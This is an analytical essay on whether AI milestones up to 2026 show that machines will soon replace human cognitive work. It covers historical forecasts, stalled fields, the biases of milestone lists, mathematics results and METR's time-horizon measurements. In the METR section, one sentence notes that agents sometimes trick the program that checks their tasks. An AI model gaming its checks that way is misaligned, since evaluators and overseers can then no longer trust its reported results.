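# Do past AI breakthroughs show that machines will soon replace human cognitive work?

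## The argument from past breakthroughs to machines that replace workers

Over the past three decades, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have matched or beaten people at chess, Go, image recognition, programming and research mathematics. Many people infer from this record that AI will soon be able to do the work of office staff, researchers and other professionals, and that employers will then use it instead of hiring people. Governments and young people choosing a profession should act differently now if they expect mass displacement by 2030 than if they expect slow adjustment over decades. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that forecasts diverge sharply even as many people regard the next few years as the critical time to plan.

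The usual list of milestones starts in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network (a program made of layers of simple calculating units that adjust to examples), won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. OpenAI released GPT-3, which writes fluent text on almost any subject, in 2020, and the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in 2024. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mentions a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and a single batch of hundreds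 of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that a computer can check.

### The five steps

Getting from that list to the conclusion about workers takes five steps.

1. The milestones form one series. Chess, Go, conversation and theorem-proving are points on a single path, so success at one is evidence about what comes next.
2. Something measurable grows underneath them. It might be the computing power that goes into training, the scores that models get on standard tests, or the length of the tasks they can finish.
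3. The growth will continue or speed up, at least for the few years that the conclusion needs.
4. What researchers measure resembles real work, so a model that does well on the tests would also do well in an office or a laboratory.
5. A system that can do the tasks replaces the worker. Once the AI is good enough and cheap enough, employers stop paying people to do them.

The argument needs all five steps to hold. If, for illustration, each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If any step fails, the record of breakthroughs is a poor reason to expect machines to replace workers, though they might still do so by some other route, such as a new method with no past trend behind it.

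Genewein and colleagues put numbers on steps 2 and 3. The computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the last decade, investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplying these rates gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

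Effective compute is an input, however, and the conclusion is about abilities. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much compute as the one before, tenfold yearly growth in compute produces only linear progress. If ability rises in proportion to compute, progress is exponential. Genewein and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and they allow that current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. Also, one of the three factors is money. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle the question. The answer matters for step 3 because budgets stop growing when investors lose patience.

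A more modest version of the argument doesn't require smarter models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, even if investment growth tails off. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Whatever today's best models can do only at enormous expense would become cheap, and anyone could buy it from competing suppliers. This version relies much less on step 3. It still needs steps 4 and 5, and its proponents concede that many cognitive tasks may continue to require humans and so become the bottleneck.

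### Tasks, jobs and replacement

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating tasks and jobs as the same thing. A *task* is a separable piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as reading a scan or fixing a software fault. A *job* is the bundle of tasks, responsibilities and relationships that an employer pays one person for. Reading scans is a large part of a radiologist's job, but the radiologist also confers with surgeons, trains juniors and answers for mistakes.

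AI *assists* (economists say "augments") a worker when it makes them faster or better but they are still necessary to the result. It *replaces* a worker when it produces the result at acceptable quality and cost with no person doing that work. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), the economist Richard Langlois made nearly the same distinction between tools and machines. In his account, a tool amplifies human skill applied directly to a task, so a carpenter with power tools is still the one building the house. A machine takes over the task, as in the making of plywood, and people design and tend the machine instead.

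Replacement at a task can shrink an occupation without abolishing it. Tawil gives a simplified example in which four cashiers are replaced by four self-checkout kiosks and one employee who oversees them. The kiosks take over scanning and payment, three jobs disappear, and the fourth becomes a different job. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, few people dispute that the first phase of AI will mix assistance with partial automation, but they disagree about whether AI will then settle into assisting workers, as earlier technologies did.

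*Cognitive work* means work whose product is information or a decision, such as a contract, a diagnosis, a program or a budget. Roughly, it is whatever a person could do through a computer, which leaves out building, cooking and most hands-on care. *Near-term* means within about five years, so by about the end of 2031. The conclusion concerns replacement in existing jobs, which is narrower than mass unemployment. Tawil points out that to infer mass unemployment, the pessimists must also assume that new jobs will not make up for the lost ones.

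### How companies make and test the models

The systems behind the recent milestones are mostly large language models, which companies make in two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the developer feeds enormous amounts of text to a neural network containing billions of adjustable numbers. At each step, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes it, the network receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After trillions of these adjustments, the network predicts text very well. To do this, it has had to learn grammar, many facts and a fair amount about how people reason in writing. It can now continue any document, but it is not yet very good at following instructions.

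In the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model tries tasks, a program or a human judge scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. This works best on a *verifiable task*, one whose result a computer can check quickly. Programming is the standard example, because bad code may fail to run or fail its tests, so a developer can let a model practise on millions of problems with no person watching. An *open-ended task* is one where success is a matter of judgment or becomes clear only later. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* that "there are no compilers for law," meaning that no program can reject a bad legal brief the way a compiler rejects broken code. AI companies therefore spend millions recruiting lawyers, doctors and accountants to judge their models' answers. This difference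 matters for step 1, because progress at verifiable tasks may be weak evidence about open-ended ones.

The numbers inside a model stay fixed once training ends. If a user corrects the model during a conversation, the correction goes into its limited working memory, but the model itself does not learn from it, as Tawil noted in April 2026. A new employee, by contrast, is usually more useful after six months than on the first day.

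An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a way to run programs, to work through many steps on its own. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Most claims about replacing workers concern agents, since few jobs consist of answering single questions.

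A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. People arguing about jobs often cite OpenAI's GDPval. Its makers picked 44 occupations that contribute heavily to US economic output and had professionals, with an average of fourteen years' experience, write 1,320 tasks from their own fields. A task takes a person seven hours on average. Expert judges compare the model's work with a human professional's and say which they prefer. On a subset of 220 tasks, Tawil reports, judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than the human's 83% of the time. That figure measures performance on self-contained assignments that somebody had already specified and supplied with the necessary background, though someone who accepts step 4 will read it as a measure of how well the model can do the work of lawyers and accountants.

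### Herbert Simon's forecast

The argument is older than any of the milestones. Its most famous early statement comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, who wrote in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965) that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early AI forecasts, dates the sentence to a 1960 essay that the book reprinted. Counting from either date, the forecast failed badly. In the mid-1980s, one of the celebrated commercial AI systems was R1, a program that configured customers' orders for new computers.

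Some of Simon's colleagues also argued from milestones, as people do now. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, listed machines that played games, others that learned to play them, and others that handled abstract problems and ordinary language. He concluded that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". Chess seemed especially important because some early researchers believed that understanding the essence of great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and Deep Blue's win did not lead to machines that matched the rest of human intellect.

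People who quote Simon's sentence usually leave out his later point that the division of labour would depend on *comparative advantage*, the principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best. A manager who types slightly better than a colleague but manages much better should still leave the typing to the colleague. Even when machines could technically do everything, Simon expected people to keep the jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of unstructured problem-solving. He accepted that machines would be able to do the tasks but rejected step 5. His forecast of the technology was wrong by decades, but Langlois, looking back from 2002, judged that the economic predictions in the 1960 essay had held up remarkably well.

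Simon's failure shows that eminent insiders can be badly wrong in the direction that flatters their field. But Muehlhauser found that later writers exaggerate the hype of the period. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machine intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. Sceptics were embarrassed too. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that no chess program could play even amateur chess, which was true only briefly. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) suggests that Simon may have been wrong only about timing.

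The two eras probably differ most in step 2. Among the early forecasts that Muehlhauser quotes from Simon and Minsky, the closest to a trend is Minsky's 1961 remark that the IBM 704 computer was solving problems ten times as difficult as it had two or three years before. He gave no measure of difficulty. People who make the argument today have decades of data on computing power and thousands of benchmark scores, so answering them properly takes more than pointing out that Simon was wrong.

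### Who accepts the argument and who rejects it

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts the argument and has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer also accepts it, and his February 2026 essay extending programmers' experience to all other professions drew more than 50 million views. So do the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reject the argument, as do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet.

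Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Marcus and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton doubt step 3. According to Tawil, they think the remaining gaps call for fundamentally new ideas, which nobody can produce on a schedule. Kahn, the AI editor of *Fortune*, expects AI to transform knowledge work by 2029 but objects to step 4, because computers can check so much of the work in programming that success there is a poor guide to law or medicine. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed at which people and organisations can change will slow step 5.

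## What a list of milestones can and cannot show

The first step of the argument is that chess, Go, conversation and theorem-proving belong to one series. Marcus, Kahn and Kapoor's group all criticize later steps and mostly leave this one unchallenged, but the rest of the argument depends on it. Unless these milestones form a series, they have no common direction or speed to project into the future. Milestone lists are poor evidence for such a series. The way people compile them would make breakthroughs seem to speed up even if they came at a steady pace, and early success in a field has often been a poor guide to later progress. In mathematics, however, better counts show that the acceleration of 2026 is real.

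### How people draw up the lists

People choose the milestones on a list after machines have reached them. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, reprints a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI systems could and couldn't do. The table doesn't include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which people added to lists of milestones once machines could do them.

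A list of milestones leaves out failed attempts, so a reader can't tell how many there were. OpenAI's release of mathematical results on 6 October 2026 is a rare case where the number of attempts is public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372, or 9%. The rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%. The 372 results are extraordinary at either rate, but the two rates lead to very different expectations for the next problem given to the model.

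Milestones also have no common unit. The October release could count as one event, 722 papers or 372 problems. It could also count as about 234 full solutions, since Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Or it could count as three results, since Leech and colleagues place at least three at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Each choice gives a different chart. Nobody knows how far Go is from chess, or how far either is from writing a good legal brief, so dividing the number of milestones by the number of years doesn't measure the speed of progress.

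Finally, people remember recent milestones better. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that two milestones occur every year and that the chance of one still being on the list halves every five years. The list then contains, on average, 2 × 2^(−a/5) milestones from *a* years ago. Over twenty years, this gives the following results.

| Age of the milestones | How many happened | How many are still listed |
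|---|---|---|
| 15–20 years | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10–15 years | 10 | 1.8 |
| 5–10 years | 10 | 3.6 |
| 0–5 years | 10 | 7.2 |

Breakthroughs in the last column appear to double every five years, or grow about 15% a year, even though the pace has not increased. Forgetting also exaggerates real growth. If the true number of milestones doubled every five years too, the two effects would multiply and the list would appear to double every two and a half years. Comparing an old list with a new one can reveal this. If a list from 2016 has many entries for 2011–2016 that today's lists leave out, forgetting explains part of the curve.

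### The first-step fallacy

Even a complete list in a sensible unit would leave open whether the early items lead to the later ones. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, used the term *first-step fallacy* for the mistake of solving part of a problem and inferring that more of the same will solve the rest. Calling the early success a "step" already assumes that there is a path and that it has an end. Hubert Dreyfus compared the mistake to climbing a hill to reach the sky, since the climber gets higher but has no reason to expect to arrive.

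Dreyfus made this case against AI research in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A review in The New York Review of Books noted that he had numerous examples of small early successes that led to overconfidence. But a conclusion can be true even if the inference to it is weak, and Dreyfus tended to argue as if showing the weakness also showed the conclusion was false. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had mocked him for this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert singled out Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots have done since the 1980s.

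The important question is whether the unsolved part of a problem needs something that the solved part didn't. This is hard to know in advance because, as Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* explains, some difficulties become apparent only after earlier ones are solved. A self-driving car has to stay in its lane before its makers can learn about rubbish blowing across the road, and it has to cope with rubbish before it can drive enough miles to encounter a fire crew. The estimate of the remaining work can therefore grow even while the work is going well.

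### Three fields that stalled

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed the press a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organisers had chosen the sentences to suit those limits. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machine translation might be achieved in important fields within three to five years.

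In 1960, Bar-Hillel explained why machine translation was so difficult. Take the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing instrument. Grammar rules don't supply that knowledge, and Bar-Hillel saw no way of giving a computer everything that readers know about the sizes and uses of things. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a US government panel set up to judge the field, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It saw no near prospect of a useful system. Most American funding for the field stopped for a decade.

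The plateau eventually ended. Some rule-based systems proved useful for narrow tasks, such as a Canadian one that began translating weather forecasts in 1977. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers stopped writing rules and instead had a computer use the Canadian parliament's bilingual records to estimate which English and French phrases usually correspond. Google put a statistical system of this kind online in 2006 and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016. Today's language models correctly translate "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example. He was right that the 1954 method would not reach the goal, but it took about half a century to find out that he was wrong to think no method could.

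Expert systems, programs made of hand-written if-then rules that captured what a specialist knew, had a shorter boom. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, recommended treatments for serious infections. In a trial on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated its choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's own doctors. R1, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Other companies rushed to write their own systems, but found that experts could not put much of what they knew into rules, that the programs failed badly on cases slightly outside the rules, and that somebody had to keep rewriting the rules as products changed. MYCIN never went into routine use, and by the end of the 1980s much of the industry had collapsed.

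Rule-based programs never got past this plateau. They are still used in tax software and similar products, but adding more rules never produced one that could do the general work of a doctor or engineer. Programs that learn from examples revived that ambition, mostly after AlexNet in 2012, and many people were slow to notice the change. Erdil quotes an influential 2013 economics paper in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne still thought that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules.

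Driverless cars looked close after 2007, when six cars finished a race that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in a mock city. In 2015 Elon Musk predicted complete autonomy in about two years, and in 2019 he promised a million robotaxis for the following year. In 2016 Ford announced a car without a steering wheel for 2021, and Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to carry most of the company's passengers by then. All of these forecasts failed. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024.

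Second Thoughts, written sixteen years after the DARPA race, pointed out that the delay came despite astounding progress. By then, driverless cars had traveled millions of miles, but they had also blundered into fire scenes and, in one case, wet concrete. People had found that they could confuse the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and the author knew of nobody who had anticipated this.

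This plateau ended too, at least for Waymo, a sister company of Google. Its driverless service had reached 14 US cities by early September 2026 (Sophia Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Six weeks later, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). The company then added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). According to state regulator's data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), the service completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, about 51,000 a day. The same data show that the cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles.

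Years of work on difficult cases, along with better machine learning, seem to have done more to make driverless car service possible than any single invention. The service still expands one mapped area at a time, while a person who learned to drive in Tampa can rent a car in Denver and drive it right away.

So the early optimists in all three fields were wrong about the date, by several years to half a century, and in two of the fields success came only after researchers changed their method. These histories are good evidence that a first success can mislead, but they don't show how often that happens. People remember them because the fields stalled, so a list of them has the same selection problem as a list of triumphs.

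In a recent case from mathematics, by contrast, early success was followed by research results. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) observes that this didn't necessarily promise much for research, since olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. Anyone wary of the first-step fallacy would have agreed. Fifteen months after the contest, OpenAI released its 372 results on open problems.

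### Moravec's paradox and which trend to extend

In translation and driving, machines handled much of what looks technical but made mistakes about things that people hardly think about, such as whether a box fits in a pen or whether concrete is wet. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described the general pattern, now known as *Moravec's paradox*: it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or board games, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things very well and without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are rather bad at it, so it is easier for a machine to match them.

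Milestone lists are full of feats that impress people, which tend to be the ones people find hard. If Moravec was right that difficulty for people is a bad guide to difficulty for machines, these lists make the remaining work look smaller than it is.

Erdil made this one of his main arguments in a second essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025). He gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all the jobs that people can do from home, and about a 30% chance that it happens within ten. When people say that AI has come so far in five years that little can be left, he asks which trend they are extending. They seem to have in mind some measure of "impressiveness", but nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can do most of those jobs. Extending the trend in labour's share of the US economy instead would put the date a century or more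 away.

Erdil preferred to look at revenue. Labour earns about 60% of US national income, and about 46% of wages go to jobs that people can do from home, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, would reach that level. At a constant percentage growth rate, it would take seven or eight years. If revenue instead kept rising by the same dollar amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries. Erdil's own forecast lies between these, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

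Nvidia's revenue in early 2025 was about seven doublings short of $20 trillion. If every doubling takes a year, revenue would reach that level in about seven years. With that slowdown, where the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, it would take about 26 years. Erdil's precedent for a slowdown is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

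The threshold is the weak point because it assumes that the AI industry would collect roughly what the workers now earn. If competition pushed the price of AI work far below their wages, AI could do all of their work while the industry collected only a fraction of $20 trillion.

Moravec's paradox affects the cost of automation. By Erdil's figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research agents were doing in early 2025. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on tasks for which evolution had prepared people better. If it did, then to do all remote work, AI would need at least as much computing power as the brains now doing it. He calculated that if chip prices kept falling at their usual rate, in twenty years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten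 times the computing power of all human brains.

### The abilities that nobody was extrapolating

Erdil had himself written a good answer to this sort of caution seven weeks earlier, in the essay that reprints Ng's table. He argued that past trends are a fair guide to how fast AI will improve at things it can already do a little, but a bad guide to things it can't do at all. He expected most of the future economic gains to come from things AI can't do yet.

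He gave several examples of the mistake. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had moved towards human ability over the previous twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. Later in the decade, a well-known book described AI as a technology for cheap prediction. That description fitted the systems of the time but not the ones that soon wrote essays and programs.

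Erdil mainly criticized Daron Acemoglu's estimate of what AI will add to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started with the 20% of US tasks, measured by wages, that large language models (LLMs) could affect. He assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. On those tasks he assumed total cost savings of about 15%, equivalent to a productivity gain of about 18%. Multiplying 4.6% by 18% gives about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's published 0.7%. Erdil thought this estimate was reasonable for "LLMs, but better" and far too low for systems that gain new abilities during those ten years.

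Erdil proposed starting from the brain instead of past trends. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. AI developers can already match both figures, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil supposed that finding one would take somewhere between the computation researchers had already used (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵ operations, a ceiling on the computation that evolution could have done. He expected the cumulative total used by researchers to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That would cover three of the fifteen or more powers of ten in the range, which gives about a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halved this because the model might be wrong. He added that developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power, so the real chance should be well above 10%.

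The 20% figure assumes that the probability is spread evenly over the powers of ten, an assumption Erdil made because he had no better one. His point about new abilities is stronger, and the events of 2026 support it. He had predicted that scientific reasoning would be among the skills more exposed to automation, because evolution never gave people an efficient way to do it.

The two essays are compatible. One says that AI will gain abilities that no current trend shows, and the other says that AI is probably further from doing *all* remote work than the speed of recent progress suggests. Neither essay bases its dates on the list of breakthroughs.

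### Counting solved problems in mathematics

A systematic count is better evidence of whether breakthroughs are speeding up than a list from memory. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before the post appeared in early December, more than in the period from 1992 to 2025. Before 2026, the most resolved in a single year was four.

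This method avoids the worst faults of a milestone list. The problems are chosen by a ranking rule, so the author can't favour the ones that machines happened to solve, and the count covers 1992 as well as 2026. The jump is also far too big for forgetting to explain. The rate rose from fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years, or less than one a year, to 32 in six months, or 64 a year, which is nearly seventy times as high. In the made-up example with the five-year halving, forgetting makes the present look only four times as busy as ten years ago.

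djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that breaks a general claim, and a tireless machine might hit on one by trying many candidates, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The OpenAI release has almost the same proportion, 78 out of 372.

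Mentions measure how much mathematicians write about a problem, not how hard or important it is. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking isn't an expert consensus. The wave is also large by this ranking, since Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems.

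Dates can also mislead. On a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 entries changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved some of them years before. In *TCS500 benchmark*, Koucký and Rozhoň deal with this for theoretical computer science by including only problems that were open on 1 January 2026, keeping solved problems on the list, and recording the earliest public solution they can find.

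No count of this kind can keep rising for long. With 32 of the top 100 gone in six months, at most 68 remain, and at that pace they would last no more than about thirteen months. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in September that people are using up a non-renewable supply of good open problems. He added that anyone can invent new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most teach nobody anything. The count may therefore fall because the good problems have run out, even if the models are still improving.

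A count of mathematical results also isn't evidence about accounting or nursing. Proofs are easier to check than almost any other work, and few people outside the field depend on them directly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results. He adds that people who harp on this misunderstand how mathematics eventually advances science and technology. That is a fair reply, but progress of that kind would be slow to replace anyone at work.

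### Many narrow systems or one general one

The older entries on the usual list came from separate machines. Deep Blue played only chess, and AlphaGo's makers had to build a different system for Go. Twenty such entries would show that good teams often succeed at the problems they choose, but the most they would show about the next problem is that somebody might build another machine for it.

Since GPT-3, a single model has often passed many milestones, which makes step 1 more plausible than it was in 1997. OpenAI says that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of its 372 results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The results span most areas of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks,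 which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. The model had used it in two problems that, in Sauer's view, "could not be farther apart". A collection of narrow programs would not apply the same idea to such different problems.

But when one model passes many tests, the results are not independent evidence, because ten passes may reflect one new ability. Second Thoughts compares this to a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments, which is no reason to expect the player to win the Tour de France. According to the essay, the AI successes of its day involved tasks that took no long, iterative thought and that a manager could have given to a new employee in the first five minutes, because they required no background knowledge.

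The first of these no longer holds. One of OpenAI's papers is a 199-page proof that narrows down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. Those zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The second still holds, in a sense. An open problem in mathematics is hard, but its statement is complete, and the model can learn the background from published papers. Much office work depends on things nobody has written down, such as what a client really wants or why the last attempt failed. If one model began to succeed at such work in several unrelated professions, without special preparation for each, that would support step 1 far more than many additional theorems would.

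## How AI progress is measured as a trend

A count of solved problems covers only mathematics. Step 2 of the argument requires a measure that applies to both weak and strong models and, ideally, relates to ordinary work. The best-known candidate is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. Epoch AI publishes a second measure, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Both measures show rapid growth that sped up around 2024. METR's data provide a much more reliable estimate of the growth rate than of any one model's time horizon.

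### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as mostly self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into classes. The set in use from January 2026 has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result.

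METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt a task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

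Next, an agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and the checking program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR's staff look through suspicious passes for cases where the agent tricked the checking program. They then fit a curve to the agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. In terms of odds, the formula is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. If *β* is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success.

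Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 20 attempts at each of five lengths of task.

| Time a person needs | Successes out of 20 | Probability on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 19 | 95% |
| 8 minutes | 16 | 81% |
| 32 minutes | 10 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 4 | 19% |
| 512 minutes | 1 | 5% |

These results are most probable when h = 32 minutes and β ≈ 1.03. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the odds of success are 0.8/0.2 = 4, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 8.4 minutes. So this agent's horizon is 32 minutes or about 8 minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be.

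The last step is to fit a trend to the horizons. Suppose that two better agents come out seven and fourteen months later, with horizons of 60 and 130 minutes. The base-2 logarithm of a horizon in minutes is the number of doublings it takes to reach that horizon from one minute. For the three agents, it is 5.0, 5.9 and 7.0. The best straight line through these points rises by 0.144 doublings a month, so the horizon doubles every 1/0.144 = 6.9 months. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon grows exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so its method would also have revealed a slowdown.

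A time horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can work unattended, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also depends heavily on the reliability required. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a *β* of about 0.8. Taken literally, the formula would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute. But METR (2026), in a list of the method's limitations, rejects estimates at that level of reliability because they would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

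An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks, but it often gets the same result each time it attempts a given task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of system-task pairs, every attempt had the same result, whereas independent attempts would have agreed about 60% of the time. Running the agent again therefore often doesn't help, and somebody has to know which tasks it fails at.

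### The record since 2019

In its first paper, in March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR updated the task set in *Time Horizon 1.1* and compared the new version with the original.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, updated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
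| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets of tasks show growth speeding up. The updated set shows faster growth than the original set over the same period, mostly because of which tasks it includes. The update lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Its 95% confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days.

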